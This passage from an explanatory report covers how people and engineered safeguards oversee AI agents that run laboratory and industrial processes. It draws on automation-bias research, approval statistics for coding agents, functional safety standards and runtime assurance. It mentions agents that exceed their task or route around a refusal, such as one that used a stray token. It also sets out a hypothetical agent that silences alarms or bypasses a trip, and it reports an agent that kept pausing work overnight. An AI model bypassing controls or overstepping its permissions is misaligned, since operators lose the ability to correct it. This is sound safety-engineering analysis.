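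These operators had the authority to act and, for most of the afternoon, enough time. But they didn't know their evidence was inaccurate, because a screen with no alarms looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm software has stopped. The phone calls were independent evidence, but the operators trusted their own system more. The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check, but its analysis software was not working properly from 12:15 to 16:04.

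A simple remedy is for the alarm software to send a signal every minute to a separate device, which sounds its own alarm when the signal stops. An agent that reports only exceptions needs the same arrangement, because otherwise its supervisor can't tell whether it has nothing to report or has crashed.

### How strongly people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to favor an automated system's output over other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system didn't report it, or to follow a wrong recommendation.

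Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges during a simulated flight, some with help from a computer that was usually right. The researchers told them the gauges were always accurate. When the computer failed to report an event, students who had its help responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

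Professionals make these errors too. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious a series of breast scans looked. Each scan came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
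|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. An operator who sees an agent's proposed setpoint before looking at the data is in a similar position. Operators would be less influenced if they recorded their own judgement first and then compared it with the agent's, though this takes longer.

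People also tend to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone who approves an agent's requests usually faces a similar task, because nearly all the requests are harmless.

### How often people check an agent's requests

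Most of the evidence about agents comes from programming, where agents ask permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% deserved refusal.

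A better measure is how many dangerous requests people catch. In Anthropic's test, according to the developer site Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). A classifier, a separate program that judges each command, stopped 937 (89%). People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic was arguing for making its classifier the default, so an independent test would be more convincing, but the gap is very large.

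Fatigue can explain why the share of dangerous commands people caught fell from 17% to 5%, but they missed 83% even when they were fresh, so sending them fewer requests won't be enough on its own.

Human approval may fail partly because of how agents request it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, a setting some users switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. These are counts of reported failures, so they don't show how often review fails overall. A laboratory prompt that displays only "run method 7" would also give the user too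 little information. It should state which sample the method uses, how much of it, and whether any will be left.

People seem to examine an agent's plans more carefully than its individual requests. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. The difference may arise partly because a plan contains more to disagree with. A plan also shows the purpose of the work, which a single command rarely does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, similarly suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start.

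Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent will keep to it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. They also questioned what a refusal achieves if the agent can find another way to do the same thing, as PocketOS's agent did when it found a stray token.

As users gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more, according to a study described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the share of sessions on full automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, and the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. This may be a sensible use of attention in programming, where people can often undo a mistake.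 It would work poorly for an agent dispensing a patient's only tissue sample, because the interruption would come too late to save the sample.

People review agents' actions afterwards less often than they should. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited what their agents did. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had often given up reading the records because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Reviewing the finished code isn't enough, because an agent can delete a file or send data somewhere while producing good code.

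### Two laboratories and an empty building

QuEra wanted its agent to work on the laser overnight, but the agent often stopped to ask for confirmation before anything it considered even slightly risky. Nobody was there to answer, so some experiments sat idle until morning. According to noze, QuEra's team still preferred an overly cautious agent to one that is not cautious enough.

The preference is reasonable, but the arrangement had two weaknesses. The agent chose when to ask, so an action it wrongly considered safe would have gone ahead without a pause, leaving the driver's limits to protect the laser. Many of the pauses were also probably unnecessary, since a failed attempt on this equipment usually wasted only a few seconds. The engineers could have approved those attempts all at once before going home and required confirmation only for the few actions that might damage hardware.

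People contributed more during the day. QuEra credits its laser specialist, Evgeny Ostroumov, with stopping the agent more than once from pursuing ideas that looked right but weren't. He could judge those ideas because he knew the physical laser, which the agent did not.

Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, used an agent to watch a quantitative polymerase chain reaction (qPCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA through repeated heating and cooling. The instrument plots the growing amount of DNA as a curve. When the agent recognises the pattern it is looking for, it asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent halts the reaction and holds the instrument at 4 °C, which keeps the DNA stable. Anthropic's one-line summary omits the researcher's approval and states only that the agent halts the procedure at the right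 moment, which would require much more autonomy.

The agent does the tedious monitoring that Bainbridge thought people do badly, and the researcher makes one decision based on a curve from the instrument. But a cycle typically takes a minute or two, and too many cycles can distort a mixture of DNA sequences, so a researcher who answers ten minutes late may be too late to prevent the distortion.

Waiting is therefore safe for QuEra's laser but not necessarily for the reaction. Whoever designs an approval request should decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. The agent could wait two minutes and then move the reaction to the 4 °C hold, provided the researcher had agreed to this beforehand and could resume the run. Waiting for consent to cool an overheating reactor would be dangerous, so an interlock should act without approval.

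Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how an alert wakes a graduate student when a fault occurs at night at the A-Lab in Berkeley. The student can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem. The cameras provide evidence that doesn't come from the agent. But waking up, logging in and understanding the fault take time, so this works only for equipment that can safely wait. The student must also know the equipment well enough to diagnose the fault just after waking.

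### The arithmetic of review

The number of reviewers fully occupied by approving every action is

*R* = *N* × *r* × *s* / 3,600

where *N* is the number of agents, *r* is the number of requests each makes per hour and *s* is the number of seconds needed to judge one. With 20 agents, 30 requests an hour and 30 seconds each, *R* is 20 × 30 × 30 / 3,600 = 5.

Five reviewers would not be enough in practice. Requests arrive unevenly, and the reviewers would have no spare time to clear a backlog, so the queue would keep growing. Adding a sixth would reduce the average wait to about 18 seconds, according to a standard queueing formula that assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times. Each reviewer would still make 100 decisions an hour and be busy 83% of the time. If they followed the pattern in Anthropic's test, their attention would fade within roughly the first half hour.

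The alternative is to approve classes of action in advance and send only the exceptions to a person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions go ahead automatically, requiring approval for risky ones and prohibiting some entirely. QLab, a quantum laboratory in Maryland, describes a control system for trapped-ion experiments that distinguishes operations needing human authorisation from those the agent can carry out on its own.

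Suppose 95% of the 600 hourly requests belong to approved classes and the other 30 go to human reviewers. Reviewers could then spend two minutes on each request, four times as long as before. That adds up to one hour of work per hour, so two reviewers would each be busy half the time.

The approach also lets errors through. Suppose that 10 of the 4,800 requests in an eight-hour shift are dangerous. If people review everything and catch 13.6% of the dangerous requests, they stop one or two. If the rules send eight of the ten to a reviewer who has more time and catches 70% of those (an assumed figure), the reviewer stops five or six. Dangerous requests would also make up 3.3% of what people review, up from 0.2%, and Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that this makes them easier to spot.

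The result depends on how well the rules sort the requests. Escalation catches more than universal review only if

*e* × *c* > 0.136

where *e* is the share of dangerous requests that the rules escalate and *c* is the share of those that reviewers catch. With *c* at 70%, the rules must escalate at least 19% of the dangerous requests. That sounds easy, but the rules can fail badly when danger comes from the circumstances rather than the type of action. Genentech's agent did something ordinary when it retried a transfer in the same well, and any list of routine actions would probably have included it. A wrong rule also applies to all 20 agents at once.

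Random checks can find some of these errors later. A reviewer who examines 1% of the automatically approved actions checks about 46 per shift. An error that affects one action in 100 has a 37% chance of appearing in one shift's sample and about a 90% chance of appearing over five shifts. An error that happens once a year will almost certainly be missed, so irreversible actions should not be in an approved class unless an enforced limit makes them harmless.

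Someone also has to write the rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies whether people without a software background can write them in plain language by describing the consequences they want to control. It notes that permission given in advance may not suit a later situation. In the biotechnology magazine GEN, Le Cong of Stanford University, who co-founded the laboratory AI system LabOS, suggests that any action the protocol doesn't explicitly mention should need human approval by default. This rule would have caught Genentech's retry if the protocol didn't allow for one. But protocols leave out much that technicians take for granted, so the rule could generate many approval requests until someone fills the gaps. Cong proposes putting the rule in the agent's instructions, where it would be advice rather than an enforced limit.

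### Fewer approvals or more

One argument for asking for fewer approvals is that people have limited attention. Each routine request uses some of it, and evidence from programming suggests that little is left for the request that matters. Constant prompts may also lead people to turn approval off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two existing ways to avoid the prompts: an isolated environment, which is safe but takes effort to maintain, and a setting that removes every prompt, which is unsafe in most situations. A person who approves by reflex may be worse than no approver, because colleagues will assume that someone has checked, and the approver may be blamed for an accident they had no real chance to prevent.

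Approvals also slow the work. Anthropic reports that business customers who used the automatic classifier completed about 25% more code changes, though this may be because keener users adopted it sooner.

The argument for more human approvals is that software checks can miss the same problems the agent misses. The classifier in Anthropic's test still missed 116 dangerous commands, even though danger is often visible in the text of a computer command. The text of a pipetting command doesn't show that the well is full of foam, but a technician who can see the plate would notice. The argument is stronger for new experiments, because nobody yet knows which of their steps are routine.

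Both arguments can be right about different actions. An agent's hundredth temperature reading needs no approval, but the first use of an irreplaceable sample justifies interrupting an expert, even if it means losing a night's work. Approving a whole campaign, as the Toronto researchers did, lets people decide when they have time to think and can see its purpose.

An organisation can also test its own reviewers. Airports insert false images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. A laboratory or control room could similarly give reviewers dangerous test requests that its software would block even if they were approved. If reviewers approve most of these, the organisation should not count their approval as protection against real dangerous requests.

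## How do plants, aircraft and nuclear stations assure automatic control?

Automatic controllers ran dangerous processes in chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear stations decades before anyone built an AI agent. Engineers in these industries assume that the controller will sometimes be wrong and that the person watching it may not notice. Their practice, called functional safety, is to add separate equipment to prevent harm, estimate how often that equipment will fail, and keep testing it as long as it is in service.

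### Separating protection from control

The general international standard is IEC 61508, and the process industry has its own version, IEC 61511. *Functional safety*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), outlines the IEC 61511 lifecycle, which starts with hazard analysis. For the reactor in the first section, engineers would ask what could make the vessel overheat, such as a stuck heater, a failed cooling pump, or an agent that writes a setpoint of 180 °C instead of 80 °C. They would then estimate how often overheating would cause an accident, compare the result with a target, such as once in 10,000 years, and decide what equipment is needed to meet it.

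Plants often use a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and final elements, such as valves. Its safety functions are meant to achieve or maintain a safe state, according to the IEC 61508 definition quoted in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022). In the reactor, one function might cut power to the heater whenever a separate thermometer reads 95 °C.

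Engineers normally design the ordinary control system for flexibility and production, and HSE warns that its failures often lead to accidents. An agent that writes setpoints is part of this system, however capable its model is, so it should not be able to change the 95 °C limit or switch off the thermometer.

People can change the limit only through a formal process. To raise it to 97 °C, they have to recheck the hazard analysis, get approval and test the result. HSE counts control of access to software functions as part of this process.

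### Integrity levels and proof tests

IEC 61508 grades the reliability of safety functions on a scale from 1 to 4. The limits below come from *TPK4120* (Vatn, 2022), a lecture summary from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

| Integrity level | Rare demands: chance of failing when needed | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
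| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is any event that requires the safety function to act. Years may pass between demands, so a broken relay can go unnoticed until the next one. Plants look for such failures with proof tests, in which a technician triggers the function and checks that it works.

Suppose undetected dangerous failures occur at a rate λ, and technicians test the function every *T* hours and repair any fault they find. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the function has failed is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), or about λ*t* when this is small. The chance climbs from zero to λ*T* and then drops back at the next test, so its average is

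PFD ≈ (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

where PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 57 years, and a test every year (*T* = 8,760 hours), the result is about 0.009. That is just inside level 2. If the plant postpones its test by three months, the average rises to 0.011 and the function falls to level 1.

The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* warns that this is sometimes untrue. For example, technicians cannot test-fire a canister of explosion-suppressing powder and then put it back into service. Suppose the yearly test finds only 90% of dangerous faults and the rest stay hidden until technicians replace the equipment after ten years. The average becomes 0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × λ × 87,600/2, or about 0.017, nearly double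 the original figure.

Suppose a second channel can also cut the heater. If the two channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed averages (λ*T)²/3, or about 0.0001, which is 86 times lower than the chance of failure with one channel. But if 10% of failures come from a shared cause, such as a technician miscalibrating both thermometers, Vatn's formula gives about 0.001, which is only nine times lower.

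Two copies of the same software share any design fault, so a second copy of an agent is a poor check on the first. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a system of agents for mission-critical engineering, identifies such faults as the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear equipment. The established defence is to use components of different design. For learned components, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

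### Multiplying the layers

Plants usually have several layers of protection against a serious accident. Layer of protection analysis estimates how often the accident would still happen by multiplying the frequency of events that could cause it by each layer's chance of failing.

Suppose an agent's mistakes would overheat the reactor 0.5 times a year. An operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the overheating one time in ten, and the automatic trip, which cuts off the heater, fails one time in 100. Harm then occurs

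0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year

or once in 2,000 years. If the target is 0.0001, this is five times too often.

The plant could meet the target with the same hardware by proof-testing the trip every 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks), which would reduce its chance of failure to 0.002. A better agent that caused only 0.1 demands a year would also meet the target, but that rate is much harder to demonstrate. The plant would have to run for about 30 years without a demand to show it with 95% confidence. IEC 61511 also doesn't let an analyst claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years, for an ordinary control system (Chambers, 2020, *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*).

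Chambers, a scientist at HSE, analyses the overfilling of a petrol tank, the kind of accident that caused the Buncefield explosion in England in 2005. One layer of protection is a high-level alarm that relies on the same gauge operators use to fill the tank. If the gauge sticks, the alarm won't sound, so Chambers gives it no credit against that fault. For other causes, Chambers credits the alarm with reducing the risk by a factor of ten, the most allowed for equipment that doesn't meet the safety standard IEC 61511. By that rule, a limit in a laboratory instrument's driver would be credited with a factor of ten at most, even if it had never failed.

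Chambers also adds up every cause of an overflow, including human errors such as opening the valve to the wrong tank. To meet the target for the worst single cause, the plant needs an extra safety function with a 0.017 chance of failure (level 1), but to meet it for all five causes together, the chance must be 0.0046 (level 2). A plant that installs an agent should likewise add the agent's mistakes to the existing causes, because assessing the agent alone would miss the total.

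### When the multiplication stops working

The reactor calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes have no effect on the layers. Suppose the agent can silence alarms it considers false. If it wrongly concludes that a thermometer is broken, it may overheat the reactor and silence the alarm. Without the alarm, harm occurs 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year, 50 times the target.

If the agent can also bypass the trip, and does so in one of every ten such cases, the trip's chance of failure becomes 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. Harm then occurs about once in 18 years, but an analyst who assumed the layers were independent would still calculate once in 2,000 years.

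Frequent demands cause a different problem. Suppose the agent can't interfere with either layer but makes 50 dangerous mistakes a year. Operators catch nine out of ten, so five a year reach the trip. Multiplying five by the trip's 0.01 chance of failing on demand gives 0.05 accidents a year, but this overestimates the rate. The trip breaks only 0.0175 times a year, and each failure can cause at most one accident, because the accident would reveal the fault and technicians would repair it. The accident rate could therefore be up to 0.0175 a year, which is 175 times the target.

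A yearly test helps little here, because if the trip breaks, the next demand will arrive in about ten weeks on average, probably before the test. IEC 61508 therefore grades functions that face more than one demand a year by their failures per hour. At 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the trip that qualified for level 2 reaches only level 1. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues confirm in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (2015) that the formula for rare demands greatly overstates the risk as demands become more common.

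An agent could push a plant into this range without anyone deciding to do so. If it retries a blocked command ten times in a few minutes, it makes ten demands on the protection. The plant should count blocked commands and treat a rise in the count as a reason to stop and repeat the analysis.

### Software has no wear rate

The rate λ describes random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks after years of use. According to Vatn, IEC 61508 quantifies only these failures. Software doesn't wear out; a fault in a program is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. Standards therefore control how developers write and check the program.

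Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, sets five levels according to the worst effect that a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition, shown to change its decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision, with both outcomes |
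| C | Major | 62 | Each statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | The main requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are down and carrying weight. At level A, the tests must show that changing either condition alone changes the decision. Developers must also trace the code back to written requirements so reviewers can find code that serves no stated purpose.

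These methods lose most of their value for a language model. A single prompt runs nearly all the code in a neural network, because the network does the same multiplications whatever the question is. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, none of which can be traced to a requirement. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, the safety consultancy Adelard says current AI generally lacks a specification of expected behaviour. This makes hazard analysis difficult and limits what testing can achieve.

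An agent told to finish a batch by Friday has a goal but no complete list of correct actions. Engineers can still write down what it must never do. The stirrer interlock described in the first section enforces one such rule, and engineers can test it.

### How much testing would be enough?

Without a specification to check the agent against, a plant might try to measure its failure rate by running it many times. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb used earlier, about 3,000 independent trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. The rule comes from requiring that an agent that fails one time in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

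0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

If one trial fails, the number rises to about 4,700. An agent can feasibly run that many trials in a fast simulator, but testing alone isn't feasible for the most dangerous functions in aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing that would take three billion hours of testing, or more than 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem for software in a 1993 article cited in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI.

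The trials also have to be independent and resemble real operation. Suppose a tester writes 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times. If failure depends mostly on the scenario, the 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 30 trials, which can't rule out a failure rate of 9%. The repeats are still useful because an agent's behaviour varies between runs. If an agent mishandles a scenario 5% of the time, one run has a 5% chance of revealing the problem, and ten runs have about a 40% chance.

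A plant that can run 20 realistic trials a day needs 150 days to complete 3,000, so if the supplier changes the model every two months, the plant never finishes testing any version. Even retraining on the same data doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. The safety specialist Peter Ladkin pointed out in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review* (2022) that researchers at Cambridge had changed how networks behaved merely by reordering the training data.

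Adelard thinks assuring a system that keeps learning during operation is probably infeasible in most cases, because someone would have to show that every possible change is safe. An agent can change even when its model stays fixed. When Genentech added the lesson about foam to its agent's reusable instructions, later runs used a slightly different agent. In a hazardous plant, such a note would need the same review as a new trip temperature. A plant can freeze the model version, the instructions and the list of tools, and rerun its tests before changing any of them, but it then loses some of the benefit of an agent that learns from its mistakes.

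Even an agent that only gives advice needs this kind of control. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial AI advice, lists site-specific safety review, validated plant models, management of change, operator training and accountable approval as conditions for any deployment.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Runtime assurance takes control away from a complex controller before it can cause harm, so engineers don't have to prove that the controller will always behave correctly. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) breaks down into four parts. A complex primary controller normally flies the aircraft. A monitor watches for an approaching violation of the safety limits. A simple backup controller, which engineers have verified, continuously calculates a safe response. Decision logic chooses which controller's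 commands reach the aircraft.

The switch has to happen while the backup still has room to recover. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 150 metres and is descending at *v* metres per second. The backup takes *d* seconds to respond and can then pull up with an acceleration of *a* metres per second squared. The aircraft loses *vd* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres before it stops descending. With *v* = 50, *d* = 1 and *a* = 10, this is 50 + 125 = 175 metres, so the backup must take over at 325 metres. If the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, the backup must take over at 750 metres.

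If engineers set the boundary too high, the backup will keep interrupting safe flight. If they overestimate *a*, perhaps because they forgot about ice on the wings, the aircraft will go below 150 metres even though every part of the software worked as designed.

Some backups are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during flight can replace this verification. The system keeps a recently calculated safe trajectory in reserve and returns to it if a new command would leave the system without a safe trajectory. In the case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Like the guarantee in *Safe-SDL*, this proof depends on how accurately the mathematical model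 describes the equipment.

An agent can replace the complex controller. In the reactor, it could choose temperatures while a fixed program monitored the vessel and took over near the limit. *GURU* applies this design to a hierarchy of agents, with a rules engine that decides when verified software should replace them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime protection because testing beforehand cannot guarantee that the system will meet only situations its designers foresaw.

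This works when engineers can measure how close the system is to danger. A thermometer can show that a vessel is nearly too hot, but no sensor shows that an experiment is about to produce a false result or that a supplier's offer is a bad one. For these errors, there may be no boundary to monitor and no simple controller that could take the right action instead.

Language models could also help write the monitor's rules. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to translate written safety regulations into checks that a computer can run. Two processing channels then ran the checks in parallel on a prototype for robots that work near people. An engineer can review the fixed rules before use, which is much easier than assuring a model that makes a fresh judgement each time.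 This review is essential because both channels will enforce the wrong rule if the model mistranslates a regulation.

### What aviation regulators have proposed

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI in aviation into levels, which it describes in a paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026). Level 0 covers background analysis that has no link to decisions. Level 1 assists people, level 2 decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

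In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (covered in a later section). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the rules for particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025). In June 2026, the agency also published draft guidance on how to assess level 3 systems, which EASA says covers operations in which the person responsible may be remote or absent. Such systems are still a long way from being permitted to fly.

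EASA acknowledges that developers may not be able to fully describe a learned system's behaviour by breaking requirements into smaller ones, as they do for conventional software. It asks for other evidence, including whether the training data represent real conditions, how robust the model is and how it performs after deployment. It also insists that using AI does not justify lower safety expectations, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

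One of its principles would be useful well beyond aviation. A software tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on that output unchecked. QuEra's laser script fits the first case because engineers could inspect and test the finished program, while an agent that decided each recovery as it happened would fit the second.

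### What nuclear regulators have said

Nuclear regulators have published principles and research on AI but few rules specific to it. The Canadian, British and American regulators stated that their joint paper on AI was neither a requirement nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). A separate British trial examined two possible uses of AI, and ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* notes that its findings are not a formal regulatory position.

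The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its rules and more than 500 regulatory guides, and reported that they are generally sufficient to accommodate AI, although some areas may need clarification. This doesn't mean the NRC is ready to let AI run a reactor; according to *GURU*, the NRC expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles, as stated in the same review.

The most detailed advice is in *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), Adelard's second report for the British regulator. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for systems with up to "limited control" before attempting fully autonomous ones. It rates a system's risk by what its failures could affect and how easily people or monitors would detect them.

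| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures hard to detect | Low | Medium | High |

The table leaves out how often failures happen, because Adelard thinks this may be too hard to estimate for AI. Many of a language model's errors belong in the bottom row, since a plausible wrong answer looks much like a right one. ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in an international project concluded that explanations alone are insufficient where the safety consequences are higher, so asking the model to explain itself would not be enough in those cases.

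A developer who puts an agent in the "no impact" column has to justify that choice in the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For an agent that schedules maintenance at a nuclear station, the main claim might be that none of its outputs can prevent the emergency cooling from working. One supporting claim would be that the agent has no network connection to the cooling system, with the wiring diagrams and a penetration test as evidence. Another would be that it can't postpone a proof test of the cooling pumps.

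The second claim is easier to overlook. An agent that lengthened the pumps' test interval from 12 months to 24 would double their average chance of failure without sending them any commands. Adelard also warns of indirect effects, such as a gradual loss of skills among staff and frequent false alarms that overload operators.

### New standards and the objections to them

In 2022, IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* by KAN, a German occupational safety body. The first international document to fill this gap was a technical report, TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Conventional protection, such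 as the reactor's independent trip, is the easiest of these uses to justify because the trip works the same way whoever chooses the setpoint.

The technical report is only informative, so ISO and IEC are turning it into a set of specifications, TS 22440. One part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. A third edition of IEC 61508 is closer to completion. IEC lists the final text of the new edition's software part as received in June 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

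The new edition sorts AI into technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but other known methods can cover what they miss. According to the draft that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment, the edition covers class I directly and class II in combination with TS 22440. A simple learned model with a few inputs might fit one of these classes. A language model that chooses its own sequence of actions is hard to place in either, so the new edition is unlikely to give a plant a way to certify an agent as a safety function.

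Critics doubt that the approach is sound even for simpler systems. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) says it is an open question how to verify learned software for safety-critical use, and criticises the way TR 5469 fits such software into a system's architecture. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues titled their 2025 investigation of the same report *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*.

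Some safety engineers worry more about the risk of waiting to use AI. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, one contributor suggests that engineers may one day have to justify not using AI that would have prevented an accident. The contributor also wants AI developers to adopt basic functional safety practices, such as managing requirements and recording which version they tested. Developers can do that now, whatever happens to the standards. The argument about preventing accidents is stronger where AI adds a warning to protection that already works than where it would replace that protection.

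### When stopping is harmful

Cutting power to the heater works because a cool reactor vessel is safe. An aircraft in flight can't be made safe by shutting it down, so its backup controller has to keep flying it. A nuclear reactor is safe after shutdown only as long as something keeps cooling it. Just after shutdown, radioactive decay still produces about 6.5% of full power, or nearly 200 MW in a reactor that normally produces 3,000 MW of heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three cores melted after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

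Some laboratory processes have the same problem on a smaller scale. If an agent runs a tank of living cells, an emergency stop that halts the stirrer and air supply may suffocate the cells.

False alarms are costly in such systems. If either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown, one false reading stops the process. Many plants therefore use three sensors and shut down only when two agree. With the failure rate used earlier and no shared causes of failure, the chance that this arrangement misses a real emergency averages (λ*T*)², or about 0.0003. That is three times the figure for two sensors, but no single faulty sensor can cause a shutdown.

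The process also needs a fallback that can take over from the agent. The simplest is to hold the last setpoint, but this is a bad choice if that setpoint was the agent's mistake. A better fallback is a fixed program with settings that people approved in advance, such as a standard stirring speed and air flow for the cells, or conventional dispatch software for a grid. The program may be less efficient than the agent, but engineers can test it thoroughly.

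Adelard treats a safe state as one reason to tolerate AI that is hard to monitor. If a system has no safe state, the fallback has to carry on the work until the repair is finished, and its operators need to remember how to run it. A fallback that nobody has used for a year may have failed unnoticed, like an untested relay. Operators should therefore switch to it on a schedule, while the agent is still working and can take over again if the fallback fails.

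## How do trading firms and drug makers keep automated decisions in check?

The backup controllers in the previous section need a sensor that shows when danger is near. Often no such sensor exists for the decisions that trading firms and drug makers have automated, like which shares to buy or whether a vial of medicine is fit to sell. Trading firms rely heavily on limits that block a bad order before the firm sends it. Drug makers test a system against written criteria before using it, then restrict changes to it.

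### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

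The fault was in SMARS, a program that split a customer's "parent" order into "child" orders for different trading venues. Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part in an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on a function named Power Peg.

Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function was supposed to count the shares traded and stop when it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, the function would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

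Knight began installing the new code on eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time. A technician missed one, and no procedure required a colleague to check the work. Installing in stages didn't expose the mistake, probably because the exchange's programme had not begun and no order yet carried the flag.

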